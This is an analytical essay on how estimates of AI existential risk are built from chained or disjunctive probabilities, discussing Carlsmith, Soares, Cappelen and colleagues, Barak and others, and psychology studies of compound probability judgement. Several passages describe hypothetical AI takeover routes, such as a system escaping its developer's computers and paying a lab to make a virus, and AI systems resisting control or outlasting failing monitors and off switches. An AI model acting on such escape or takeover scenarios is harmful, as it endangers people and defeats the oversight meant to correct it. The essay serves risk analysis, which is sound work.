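Because the arithmetic is valid, a critic of a six-stage estimate has to identify a particular number that is wrong, or a route to catastrophe that the stages miss, and say roughly how much correcting it would change the total. It isn't enough to count the stages or to point out that the author could have hedged. Adding a route worth a tenth of a percentage point would barely change Carlsmith's 5%, but adding one worth six points would more than triple Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6%.

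A critic who objects to the conditioning needs to name something the stages have in common, give a probability for it, and explain why the estimator hasn't already allowed for it. The simplest way to check whether the estimator has is to ask for each later probability twice, first without assuming that any stage has happened and then assuming that all the earlier ones have. If the answers are the same, the estimator thinks the earlier stages carry no information about the later one. That is occasionally true, as with tosses of a fair coin, but the estimator needs to defend it when the subject is AI and the earlier stages have contradicted their expectations.

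By this standard, the charge against Silver is fairly strong. His belief about populist candidates is a plausible shared cause, a modest probability that it was wrong gives a total of about 11%, and he later agreed that his figure should have been about that high. Soares identified a reason for Carlsmith to recheck his later premises, and Carlsmith accepted it for one of them. Their estimates still differ mostly because they disagree about whether alignment is hard and whether society would respond well, and no general rule about stages can settle those questions.

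Bentham's Bulldog's argument depends entirely on what the good behaviour of present systems reveals about more powerful ones. Harms argues that it reveals little, and if he is right, three of the five probabilities are too optimistic. He doesn't want to replace 2.6% with a better number, because he dislikes arguing over people's p(doom) and would rather argue about the systems themselves.

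## The case that survival needs many successes

Soares disagrees with Carlsmith about more than the probabilities of individual premises. In his 2022 post, published under the username So8res, he wrote that most possible outcomes are ruinous and that people can avoid ruin only by following a narrow and treacherous course. This describes catastrophe as the default in the sense that it makes up most of the range of possibilities. He supports the claim with a list of things that have to go right.

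He had explained why the course is narrow a year earlier, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks that to be safe, people have to carry out a "pivotal action", such as using an AI system to stop any other system from wiping out humanity, and then leave the future in good hands. A system that doesn't care about people has an easier job, because it can use cruder and more destructive methods. He also thinks partial success would achieve little. If people got 90% of the way to designing a protein factory, as a step towards the tiny machines they need, they could do some impressive things but wouldn't save 90% of the world. Carlsmith was less sure that technology works this way, and pointed out that aeroplanes improved gradually after first flights of only a few hundred feet.

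### What has to go right

Four of the sixteen items on Soares's list concern the world as a whole. There has to be a plan that would prevent destruction using a system no more powerful than people can realistically align, and a leading organisation has to know about the plan and accept it. Some leading organisation also needs enough time to build, align and use its system, which Soares thinks probably requires either a lead of several years or rivals who are all cautious and friendly. Finally, governments must not stop the plan from working through erratic action.

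Five items are technical. Alignment researchers have to play a central part in building AGI. They have to see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and they have to work on the problems productively. They have to succeed without a long sequence of discoveries that each depend on the last, or else have much more time. They also have to do a lot of the work before any AGI exists to study, unless the world can hold off releasing a misaligned one while they finish.

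The other seven concern the organisation that reaches AGI first. Its teams have to care about alignment in the right way, and its managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones, probably under immense pressure. Somebody has to notice the warning signs, and may need a great deal of influence to get anyone to act on them. The team also has to avoid leaking the technology, giving away the ideas behind its lead, or splitting up in a way that spreads the technology. Soares thinks a bigger lead could give the team three years instead of six months to work on alignment after reaching AGI.

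He gives no probabilities for these items and calls the list a toy model. But his conclusion doesn't require much pessimism about any single item. If the sixteen were independent and each had an 85% chance of going right, the chance that all of them did would be about 7%.

Soares's figure of more than 90% covers only misalignment. He leaves out deliberate misuse because, if humanity had cleared all these hurdles, he would feel fairly optimistic about how reasonable the people in charge would be. Bentham's Bulldog considers misuse the larger risk, at 8% compared with 2.6% for misalignment. Adding misuse would change Soares's total little, since it matters only in the less than 10% of futures that survive misalignment. Even a 30% risk of disaster in those futures would add less than three percentage points.

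One commenter objected that the argument assumes, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. A respondent defended this premise by arguing that human intelligence is easy to beat. Evolution never selected people for scientific ability, and most people can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, surpassed 2,500 years of human play after about 72 hours of playing itself. The respondent admits that this is a strong hint, not a proof. Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, while an AI attempting a takeover would have only partial knowledge of the world.

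Including the omitted premise can lower the estimated risk considerably. Suppose there is a 95% chance that something on the list goes wrong, but a rogue system then wins only 70% of the time. The risk falls to about 67%, provided that people who defeat one such system don't later release another.

### Whether every item is necessary

Soares's 2021 comments contain a shorter list, which he offered as an example of a conjunctive argument about survival. To reach 2070 alive, it says, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, *and* a fairly easy alignment problem, *and* a research culture that handles alignment competently. Someone trying to sound suitably uncertain might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%:

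$$0.50 \times 0.75 \times 0.60 = 0.225$$

That is a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said explicitly that these weren't his numbers.

Carlsmith replied that the answer depends mostly on whether humanity needs all three, and that nobody should be certain it does. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. He also found it hard to say what "the probability that we need all three" would mean, because it seemed to require putting a probability on one of his own probabilities.

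We can avoid that difficulty by asking how likely survival is with all three conditions (*a*) and how likely it is when at least one is missing (*b*):

$$P(\text{survival}) = 0.225a + 0.775b$$

The original 22.5% comes from taking *a* as 100% and *b* as zero. If *a* is 90% and *b* is 30%, the probability of survival is about 44%. If *a* is 60% and *b* is 5%, it is about 17%. A list like this can therefore understate the chance of survival if its conditions aren't all necessary, or overstate it if they aren't sufficient.

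Soares accepts that the items on his longer list aren't all strictly necessary. A good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team or for poor coordination between countries. If survival requires good technical work, good coordination and a good organisation, and each independently has a 30% chance, the chance of survival is 2.7%. But if the 30% for technical work is made up of a 10% chance that the work is good enough to ensure survival by itself and a 20% chance that it still needs the other two, the chance of survival rises to 11.8%.

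He also accepts that humanity might avoid the alignment problem, for instance by learning to run copies of human brains on computers before anyone builds AGI. That possibility sets a minimum for the chance of survival, however long the list gets. But he is pessimistic about every such alternative he knows of, and in 2021 he said most of his hope came from surprises he hadn't thought of.

### Incompetence as a common cause

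Soares expected critics to say that he couldn't just multiply the items' probabilities, because the items are correlated. He agreed and named humanity's general competence as the main link between them, since a world that can solve one of these problems can probably solve others. He added that listing more problems can't push his estimate of the chance of survival below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's future competence.

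Suppose, using invented numbers, that a competent humanity would get each of the sixteen items right 98% of the time, and an incompetent one 70% of the time. The chance of getting all sixteen right is then 72% in the first case and 0.3% in the second. If humanity has a 5% chance of being competent, its overall chance of survival is about 4%. The chance of survival is 15% if the chance of competence is 20%, and 36% if it is 50%. The result depends almost entirely on the estimated chance of competence, so a reader who disagrees with Soares about that can accept his whole list without accepting his conclusion.

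Soares's evidence for incompetence comes largely from the coronavirus pandemic. By his account, the US federal government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and warned citizens not to use such equipment. He also says that technical alignment work is a tiny fraction of the AI field, that it comes mostly from his own community, and that most of it doesn't seem to even try to address the problems he considers lethal. He doesn't expect a shock to improve matters, because shocks can push people in strange directions. After the 2012 American elections, he sensed pressure building among voters and hoped it would produce a party devoted to reason or individual rights, but the 2016 election turned out very differently.

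Carlsmith agreed that the pandemic and the 2016 election were instructive, but he thought some kinds of incompetence might help. People distrust strange new technologies, overreact to small accidents and regulate heavily, as they have with nuclear power. If he is right, the items on the list may not all fail together. A clumsy government might block a good plan but also slow AI down enough to give researchers the time they need.

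Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about how AI companies would behave. Soares can imagine developers discovering that a system is drawing up plans to kill everyone, retraining it until the plans stop appearing, and carrying on. Carlsmith thinks a company head who saw such a plan would react much more strongly, but is less sure about subtler signs.

Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about how much time researchers will have. Soares expects alignment to be too hard to solve between the arrival of the first sufficiently capable system and the moment somebody releases one, though he doesn't claim it is harder than any problem humanity has solved. He would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070. Carlsmith expects researchers to spend years working with systems capable enough for them to learn about the real problem. If he is right, several of the technical items become easier.

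### Reaching a state where catastrophe stays unlikely

The forecaster Eli Lifland, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, made a related complaint. Good players of strategy board games think about "win conditions", positions from which they can be fairly confident of winning. He argued that people should think about AI the same way and ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. One example is a world where the major developers have agreed to slow down, trustworthy but weaker AI systems watch for dangerous ones, and researchers are making a lot of progress on alignment.

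Lifland's standard requires more than avoiding one disaster. The world could reach 2070 unharmed while dozens of companies are each one mistake away from releasing a system that could take over. Carlsmith's calculation would count that as survival, because nothing had gone wrong by his deadline, but humanity would not yet have won by Lifland's standard.

Lifland thought Carlsmith's wording led people to underestimate the risk, because it encourages them to picture a particular AI system or set of systems and ask whether it would disempower humanity. The harder question is whether humanity can reach a state in which *no* developer will release such a system. If twenty developers each had an independent 95% chance of never releasing one, the chance that none of them ever did would be only 36%. With many developers, some of Carlsmith's premises may therefore deserve probabilities high enough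 to feel overconfident.

Lifland's own estimates for the six premises multiply to 30%, about six times Carlsmith's original total. The two agree on the first and last premises. They differ most on whether safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (75% for Lifland, 40% for Carlsmith) and whether a costly failure would grow into permanent disempowerment (80% for Lifland, 40% for Carlsmith). Lifland put the risk of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at 35–40%. He reached these figures using Carlsmith's conjunctive format, so the format doesn't necessarily produce a low estimate.

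Carlsmith thought that estimating the chance of a nearly ideal future would be too broad a task, because it would have to cover misuse, disappointing futures without catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. But he agreed that a state in which nobody releases such systems is important, and that his report could have said more about it. Lifland answered that one can ask whether a state is stable enough to prevent catastrophe without asking whether it is ideal.

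### Four barriers and the need for them to last

Cappelen and colleagues also require lasting safety, since they ask whether humanity will survive AI for a few thousand years. They compare their four routes to survival with slices of Swiss cheese. Each is a barrier with holes in it, and catastrophe happens only if it gets through all four. Catastrophe therefore requires a chain of failures, just as it does in the five-step estimate by Bentham's Bulldog. But a chain of failures is likely if each failure is likely:

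| Chance that each barrier fails, given that the earlier ones have failed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9⁴ = 65.6% |
| 50% | 0.5⁴ = 6.25% |
| 10% | 0.1⁴ = 0.01% |

The chances needn't be equal. Someone who gives a scientific barrier a 10% chance of saving humanity, a ban 20%, harmless goals 50% and oversight 40% gets a 21.6% chance of catastrophe. The paper also considers a hesitant pessimist who thinks each barrier has between a 5% and a 25% chance of working. It gives a range of roughly 24% to 81% for the chance of catastrophe, but the lower figure should be 32%, since 24% is what five barriers would give. In the two extreme rows of the table, the optimist's chance of catastrophe is 6,561 times lower than the pessimist's. The paper mistakenly says that the optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times higher, when it is only about three times higher.

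The case for high failure rates is that each barrier needs many successes. A ban requires decision-makers to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, to judge that the dangers outweigh the benefits, and to coordinate with rivals who could gain by cheating. An accident might bring about a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But air pollution kills about seven million people a year and has not led to a general ban on the devices that cause it. A ban would also have to last, and none of the precedents Cappelen and colleagues cite has held for a thousand years.

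Harmless goals might not last either. Companies want AI workers that help them beat their competitors, which already means favouring some people over others. If a company built a system that had no interest in humanity and left Earth, the company would build a more useful one. Powerful systems may also compete with people for resources or resist attempts to control them.

Oversight has to succeed the most times, because people have to catch and disable every dangerous system with monitors and off switches that sometimes fail. If the annual chance of a fatal failure is just 0.1%, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years and a 5% chance of surviving three thousand. For an even chance of surviving three thousand years, humanity would have to keep the annual risk to about 1 in 4,300.

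These calculations assume that the risk stays constant, but AI might help people improve their safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety measures won't always keep pace with AI's abilities, so there will be periods when existing controls can't handle some new ability. Such periods make catastrophe likely in the long run only if they keep occurring without getting much safer. If the first carried a 5% risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would never reach 10%.

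They conclude only that the probability of catastrophe is at least 5%. To put it at 5% or lower, someone who gives a scientific barrier or a ban an 80% chance of saving humanity must also believe that, if both fail, harmless goals or oversight will have at least a 75% chance of succeeding. The argument is a reasonable challenge to people who dismiss the risk, but it lends little support to a figure above 90%.

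### Ways to survive that nobody listed

Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), observes that people debating AI risk usually assume that humanity will survive and then ask what could destroy it. Cappelen and colleagues instead start from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and look for what could prevent that. Futures that nobody has thought of therefore count as survival in Carlsmith's calculation and as catastrophe in a list of survival stories.

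For this reason, Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, argues that the survival-stories method gives an upper bound on the risk and the traditional method a lower bound, and that people should use both. Dung's main example of a missing story is a world with many superintelligent systems, where aligned systems might keep misaligned ones in check without people having to detect or disable anything.

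Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a fifth survival story and agree that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons not to, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The friend might stay away for some other reason, but that would be surprising. The analogy works because people have plenty of experience with parties. It is harder to know whether a list of ways to survive superintelligence is nearly complete, since nobody has seen a civilisation do it.

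Adding a fifth barrier multiplies the risk by that barrier's chance of failure. If it had a 30% chance of saving humanity when the others had failed, the pessimist's 65.6% would fall to 46%. Cappelen and colleagues give several reasons why the chance might be lower. The systems might fight instead of bargaining, misaligned systems might find it easy to destroy humanity even with aligned ones around, and alignment might make a system less capable than its rivals.

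Each method gives a valid bound only if the probabilities of the items it lists are correct. Someone who greatly overestimates the chance that alignment will work can get an "upper bound" below the real risk. The time frames must also match, because the risk before 2070 can't be directly compared with the risk over several thousand years.

Rory Svarc, another critic, objected that conflicting goals needn't lead to destruction, since countries often have them without wiping each other out. Cappelen and colleagues replied that countries deter one another because each can do the other serious damage, but humanity might have no way to deter a much more powerful AI. They also noted that countries might well cause an extinction-level disaster over thousands of years.

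### Barak's list of routes to disaster

A more recent list starts from the ways things could go wrong. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, published *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* in 2026. He describes five families of bad outcome:

- people use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon
- AI systems disempower people or cause mass harm
- a small group takes control of a democratic country
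- authoritarian countries gain power over democratic ones
- a "hot mess" develops, in which many smaller problems combine

He gives no numerical probability for any of them. The families can overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some futures twice. The list is also broader than most accounts of AI catastrophe, because it includes outcomes that are terrible for the United States but leave people in control of the world's future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly warns that the many routes to disaster can interact but don't combine into a universal risk equation.

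Barak thinks the hot mess is the most likely family if things go badly. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and the backlash slows the construction of data centres. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the US government responds by restricting new models to national security and the companies' own research. China starts a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

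That story is a long conjunction, so this exact sequence is very unlikely. A disaster of this kind could still be fairly likely if a great many other sequences would end as badly. Barak doesn't estimate their number or combined probability. He calls himself an optimist and thinks things will "more likely than not" go well, which implies less than a 50% chance of disaster even on his broad definition.

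## The charges made in reply: the conjunction fallacy and the reverse multiple-stage fallacy

Barak's story about a public backlash, a terrorist attack and a secret Chinese programme is easier to picture than the general claim that things will go badly, but each added detail makes it less likely to come true. Anyone who thinks the story is more probable than the general claim commits the conjunction fallacy, the error many people made in experiments about a fictional woman called Linda.

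In his review *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, Bentham's Bulldog denied that his five-step estimate committed the multiple-stage fallacy. He countered that people also often "fail to multiply together the many probabilities needed for an argument to be right", and added that errors are possible in both directions.

His definition is looser than the psychologists'. Suppose someone gives each of five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and gives the whole argument 75%. They haven't rated the combination above any of its parts, so they haven't committed the fallacy in the strict sense. But the five probabilities multiply to about 33%, so 75% is far too high.

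### Stories and general claims

The charge is fair against a forecast that depends on a single story. In one such story, an AI system escapes from its developer's computers, earns money online, pays a laboratory to make a virus and releases it everywhere at once. If each of these four steps has a 50% chance given the ones before, the whole story has about a 6% chance, however gripping it is. Bentham's Bulldog complains that Yudkowsky and Soares often present a parable or metaphor and then treat the conclusion as certain, when a story can only show that something is possible.

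The charge does not apply to a claim that could come true in many different ways. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would defeat humanity about as surely as the chess program Stockfish would beat a human player. Stockfish's victory is close to certain, even though nobody can predict its moves and any particular sequence of forty moves is extremely improbable. Ruling out one way of killing everyone therefore may not lower the total probability much. When Bentham's Bulldog suggested that there may be no cheap technology capable of killing everyone, Harms answered that AI systems could use robots with guns, or offer people something more fun than sex and wait for them to die out.

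The chess comparison needs independent support. People are sure that Stockfish will win because chess programs have beaten people in a great many games, and there is no comparable record for superintelligence. Bentham's Bulldog similarly objects that real life isn't chess.

Whether to multiply by an item's probability depends on what happens if the item is false. If the AI system can't get a virus made, it may find another weapon, so including the virus lowers the probability of that story but not necessarily of catastrophe. If no AI system ever has a reason to harm people, no version of the takeover story happens, so the probability that some system will have such a reason belongs in any estimate of the risk from AI takeover.

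### Answering objections one at a time

Bentham's Bulldog's looser version of the charge is stronger against a habit that a critic of Soares described on the Effective Altruism Forum. When someone gives a reason why AI might not cause a catastrophe, an advocate offers a rebuttal, which may be anything from wrong to very compelling, and then treats it as a justification for giving doom the highest possible probability.

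Suppose there are five separate reasons to hope that AI won't cause a catastrophe, and each rebuttal has an 80% chance of being right given that the earlier ones are. The chance that all five rebuttals are right is about 33%. Someone who argues that catastrophe is the default can therefore have a convincing rebuttal to every reason and still be wrong, because one good reason for hope may be enough.

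A defender of Soares asked the critic for an example, and whether the critic was accusing Soares of reasoning this way. Soares's comments on Carlsmith's report don't fit the description, since he wrote down three probabilities and multiplied them to get 77%. Someone could still argue that two of those probabilities, both 95%, are much too high, but that is a different objection from saying he failed to multiply.

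Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also give the wrong answer. One commenter objected to Bentham's Bulldog's calculation that five steps at 90% each give only 59%, because mistakes in the five predictions would probably be correlated. The 59% is right if each 90% is the probability of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. But a reader may instead be 90% sure of each claim separately. That reader should be 90% sure of all five together if the claims can only be wrong together, and 50% sure if no two can be wrong at once.

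Harms adds that Yudkowsky expected the multiple-stage fallacy to be especially common among people who know about the conjunction fallacy. Someone who has learned that details make a story less likely may lower their estimate of its probability for every detail, including those that almost follow from the rest. For example, if an AI system has already taken control of every army, adding that it also controls the police should barely change the estimate.

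### Routes that overlap

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum describes "a kind of reverse multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone who wants an event to look likely splits it into many ways it could happen, slightly overestimates the probability of each and adds the probabilities together. The total can be far too high even though no single estimate looks wrong.

Suppose a pessimist lists ten routes to catastrophe and gives each a 15% chance. Adding them gives an impossible 150%. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one is

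$$1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 0.80$$

If they all rise or fall together, so that either all ten happen or none does, the chance is just 15%.

Most real lists will be somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world is fragile, in which case each route has a 55% chance, and otherwise each has a 5% chance. Every route still has a 15% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now 52%.

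| How the ten routes are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| Independent | 80% |
| Linked by a 20% chance that the world is fragile | 52% |
| All happen or none does | 15% |

An estimator can reach the 52% by taking the routes in order and assuming each time that the earlier ones haven't led to catastrophe. The first has a 15% chance, the second about 10%, and the tenth only 5%, because each route that doesn't lead to catastrophe is evidence that the world isn't fragile. Failing to lower the later probabilities is the reverse of the usual mistake with Carlsmith-style chains, which is failing to raise them enough.

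Some routes may also be the same route under two names. Harms lists dangers missing from Bentham's Bulldog's steps, including people gradually losing power and people being outcompeted, and many futures would fit both descriptions. Harms hasn't counted anything twice, because he gives no probabilities for them, but a reader who assigned 15% to each might count the same futures twice.

Reluctance to assign very small probabilities causes a separate error, even when the routes are independent. If ten routes each have a 0.1% chance, the total is about 1%. Someone who gives each route 2%, because anything lower seems unreasonable, will get about 18%.

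#### When nobody writes the numbers down

The forum post's author rarely saw anyone do this sum explicitly. More often, people say that "the case for X is disjunctive" and leave the overestimate implicit. The error is then hard to check, because they give no figures to dispute and a disjunctive case is compatible with a risk of either 15% or 80%.

Soares's list of conditions for survival, posted as So8res, is an example, since it has no probabilities. The critic on the forum complained that the post mostly states what Soares believes has to go right, so readers can only judge each item by how plausible it feels. On the item about governments, the critic thought the relevant body would be the American defence department, which seemed much more competent than the agencies that had handled the pandemic. The critic suggested that the department might, for example, block exports of chip-making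 equipment to China.

Soares anticipated the charge, which he called the "dual fallacy". His answer is about humanity's general competence, and it makes his argument depend much less on the length of the list.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post whose author was about 75% confident in its claims, holds that multiplying the probabilities of stages gives systematically low answers. If this happens because people underestimate how closely the stages are linked, the same error should make the total probabilities for long lists of routes to catastrophe systematically high. One commenter on the reverse fallacy concluded from this symmetry that people should stop presenting long lists of either kind and give only a few strong reasons.

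### Twenty-four things that have to work

A dialogue on LessWrong applies the charge to a particular argument for doom. Its pessimist, Doomimir, holds that developers can correct AI systems while the systems are weaker than people but not afterwards, so their safety methods have to work on the first try that matters. He supposes that 24 things change between the two periods. He argues that even if developers foresee and prepare for 18 of them, some of their solutions will fail, and they will have nothing ready for the other six.

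His questioner, Simplicia, asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy, used this time to make survival look improbable. Suppose the true chance of success is 90%. Somebody divides success into twenty-four requirements, and a listener treats them as independent and gives each a confident-sounding 95%:

$$0.95^{24} \approx 0.29$$

To get back to 90%, the listener would have to give each requirement

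$$0.9^{1/24} \approx 0.996$$

If the chance of failure at each point is 5%, the total risk of catastrophe is 71%. For the total risk to be 10%, the chance at each point must be less than half a percent. Few people can tell by intuition whether a failure has a 5% chance or a 0.4% chance, but the difference changes the total risk by a factor of seven.

The calculation assumes a 90% chance of success, so it can't show that Doomimir is wrong about the risk. Simplicia also takes a figure as extreme as 0.996 as a sign that the requirements aren't independent. This argument is weaker, because independent parts can be extremely reliable. For example, a car usually starts even though far more than twenty-four parts have to work.

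A commenter illustrated dependence with a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue. The chance of drawing a hundred blue beans in a row is one in three, because the first bean determines the colour of the rest. Treating the draws as independent, and so multiplying one-third by itself a hundred times, gives practically zero. If training either gives an AI system the aims its makers intended or doesn't, the twenty-four changes might be like beans from this jar, and a system that came through the first few safely would very probably come through the rest.

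#### The image-generator analogy

Simplicia's example of such dependence is software that makes pictures from written descriptions. Someone could have argued that no one would ever build a good image generator, because it would have to learn what hands and birds look like, and which colours and compositions people enjoy. Solving all those problems separately at the first attempt sounds hopeless. But the problems weren't independent, and people have since built image generators.

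A commenter replied that nobody solved the problems of image generation at the first attempt. The early generators produced crazy pictures, and developers could keep improving them because a bad picture does no terrible harm. This is a serious objection. If each attempt had an independent 29% chance of success, developers would have an 82% chance of at least one success in five. Good image generators are therefore evidence that many apparently separate problems can share a solution, but weak evidence that the solution will work the first time.

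Another commenter suggested looking at how developers have dealt with smaller problems. If a team fixed problems A, B and C only after they appeared, we should think it less likely to prevent problem D, but if it prevented the first three, we should be more confident. By this standard, the history of image generators counts slightly against Simplicia, since their developers fixed the strange pictures after seeing them.

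The dangerous first try might also never come. A third commenter pointed out that if people keep getting better at controlling AI systems, a system that could have overpowered them with today's safeguards might be harmless with later ones. The commenter thought controlling superintelligence was as doubtful as aligning it, but this hope doesn't depend on getting twenty-four things right at once.

Simplicia finally asks for a version of the argument that doesn't rely on twenty-four independent dangers. Doomimir calls the question stupid and doesn't answer it. An answer would have to explain why a system that had kept its makers' aims through the first dozen changes would still be likely to lose them in the next dozen.

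### The same device used against a hope

Harms himself uses a chain of requirements when he attacks Bentham's Bulldog's fourth step, the 60% chance that people shut down dangerous systems after a near miss. He writes that the AI would have to be scary, and people would have to notice, band together against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He quotes Bentham's Bulldog's own remark that five steps at 80% each come to about one in three, and calls the 60% "insanely overconfident".

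To get 60% from five steps, each needs about a 90% chance given the ones before. For some of the steps, that isn't obviously too high. Governments that had already noticed a dangerous system and united against it might well win. The last step is also stricter than it needs to be, since Harms's own restatement of it, which Bentham's Bulldog approved, requires only a ban that slows development until researchers solve alignment. Harms has a stronger case for doubting that people would be frightened enough to act in time. He expects governments to respond to an attack with an AI-made bioweapon by closing civilian projects and racing to build superintelligence themselves.

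Even if Harms is right about the whole chain, replacing 60% with 33% raises the total risk only from 2.6% to 4.4%. Most of the gap between his estimate and that of Bentham's Bulldog must therefore come from other steps.

### Routes and barriers that nobody listed

Overlap between the listed routes to catastrophe can make the risk look higher than it is, while missing routes, which Harms calls "unknown unknowns", make it look lower. A list of ways to survive can also be incomplete. Bentham's Bulldog considered adding a probability that something he hadn't thought of would prevent doom, but decided against it.

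Someone with a low estimate of the risk has more reason to worry about missing routes to catastrophe than about missing barriers, and the reverse is true for someone with a high estimate. If the estimate is 2.6%, an unlisted barrier that stopped 10% of catastrophes would lower it to 2.3%, while an unlisted route that caused catastrophe in 10% of the remaining futures would raise it to 12%. If the estimate is 90%, the same barrier would lower it to 81%, and the same route would raise it to 91%.

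Yudkowsky has argued that surprises mostly make things worse. If an engineer's model implies that a rocket won't fly, a mistake in the model is unlikely to mean that the rocket will fly after all. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this is true of detailed calculations about a particular rocket, but that someone with a general argument that people could never invent space flight should have assigned a substantial probability to the argument being wrong. He thinks the case for doom is more like that general argument. Pessimists who think survival requires getting many exact details right will find the particular rocket a better comparison.

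### Regrouping the items

Anyone who has made either kind of list can test it by merging the items into a few groups and estimating each group afresh. Suppose Simplicia's listener sorts the twenty-four requirements into four groups of six and gives each group 95%. The overall probability is then 81%, compared with 29% when each requirement gets 95%. The two sets of estimates are inconsistent, because six independent requirements at 95% each give a group only a 74% chance. The test doesn't show which set is better, but the listener now knows which estimates to re-examine.

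Harms similarly proposes that Bentham's Bulldog replace his five steps with two: people might never build superintelligence, and if they do, it might be fine. On Bentham's Bulldog's figures, the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence is only 2.9%. Harms thinks anyone who puts that chance below 5% is overconfident or uninformed. Bentham's Bulldog can reject that threshold, but he should be willing to defend 97% when asked directly how likely superintelligence is to be safe.

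The same test works on Soares's sixteen conditions. If each independently has an 85% chance of going right, the seven about the leading organisation have a 32% chance of all going right. A reader who finds 85% reasonable for each condition might still think the organisation has a 60% chance of doing well enough on all seven. Using 60% for that group and keeping the other nine conditions at 85% each raises the chance of survival from 7% to 14%.

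## How people judge compound events

If seven independent conditions each have an 85% chance of being true, the chance that all seven are true is about 32%. A reader who gives each condition 85% but all seven together 60% has therefore rated the combination almost twice as high as they should. People make the same mistake in games of chance, where nobody disputes the right answer. Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971), in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice*, studied situations in which success depends on choosing correctly at each of several more or less independent stages, as on a journey with several changes of transport. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, lists their study as one of three early ones in which people substantially overestimated the chance of such combinations.

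In another of the three, *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Bar-Hillel had people choose between bets on marbles drawn from a bag. In the bets with seven draws, the marble went back into the bag after each draw.

| Bet | What wins | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | One red marble from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Conjunctive | Seven reds in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
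| Disjunctive | At least one red in seven draws from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred the conjunctive bet to the simple one, and the simple bet to the disjunctive one, so they chose the worse bet both times.

Overestimating the chance of a conjunction and underestimating the chance of a disjunction are the same mistake. Someone loses the disjunctive bet only by drawing seven white marbles in a row from a bag that is 90% white, which is as likely as winning the conjunctive bet by drawing seven reds in a row from a bag that is 90% red. A person who thinks such a run is more likely than not will want the conjunctive bet and avoid the disjunctive one, and those choices are consistent. By De Morgan's laws, anyone who overestimates the chance that every condition for survival holds must also underestimate the chance that at least one fails.

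Both sides of the AI dispute can therefore cite the marble results. People who judge a chain of events as a whole will tend to overestimate the chance of catastrophe if they think of it as a chain of failures, and the chance of survival if they think of survival as a chain of successes.

The bets show the direction of the error but not its size, because someone who picks the conjunctive bet over the simple one lowers their chance of winning by only two percentage points.

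### Anchoring on a single step

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, attributed these choices to anchoring, which means starting from a readily available number and adjusting it too little. In the conjunctive bet, people start from the 90% chance of drawing red once. They know that seven reds in a row are less likely, so they adjust down, but not far enough. In the disjunctive bet, they start at 10% and don't adjust up far enough.

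Even plainly irrelevant anchors affect estimates. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of long chains. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median guess was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second, while the right answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated too little, which would explain why both groups guessed low and why the group that began with the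 large numbers guessed higher.

Tversky and Kahneman expected anchoring to make people too optimistic about plans, such as a product launch, that need many things to go right, and too relaxed about complex systems, such as nuclear reactors, that can fail if any one essential part does. Soares's sixteen conditions for survival resemble a plan because all of them must hold, and at 85% each they multiply to only 7%. A reader who starts at 85% and comes down to 40% has made more than half the necessary adjustment but still overestimates the chance of survival more than fivefold. With Carlsmith's six premises, anchoring would instead lead a reader to overestimate the chance of catastrophe. A reader who starts at about 60%, a typical probability for one premise, and comes down to 20% would reach four times the 5% that Carlsmith's figures imply.

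### Estimating small probabilities

Fischhoff asked people to estimate probabilities rather than make choices. He showed them sets of three spinners, each a disc with a black sector, and asked how likely it was that all three arrows would stop in the black. The correct answer was 12.5%, 1.6% or 0.2%, depending on the set. In the simplest set for each answer, the three black sectors were equal (half, a quarter or an eighth of each disc). The other sets had unequal sectors that gave the same probabilities.

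He also varied the story. Some people imagined winning $100 if all three arrows landed in the black, and some saw three percentages without any spinners. Others read that the spinners stood for a leak from a hazardous landfill, exposure to the leaked chemicals, and illness from the exposure. Another group made up their own events, such as an international event with a 75% chance of happening.

Fewer than half the people consistently kept the combined probability at or below that of the least likely part, however he asked the question. As a group, they greatly overestimated the probability of the combinations. Even those who followed the rule tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities.

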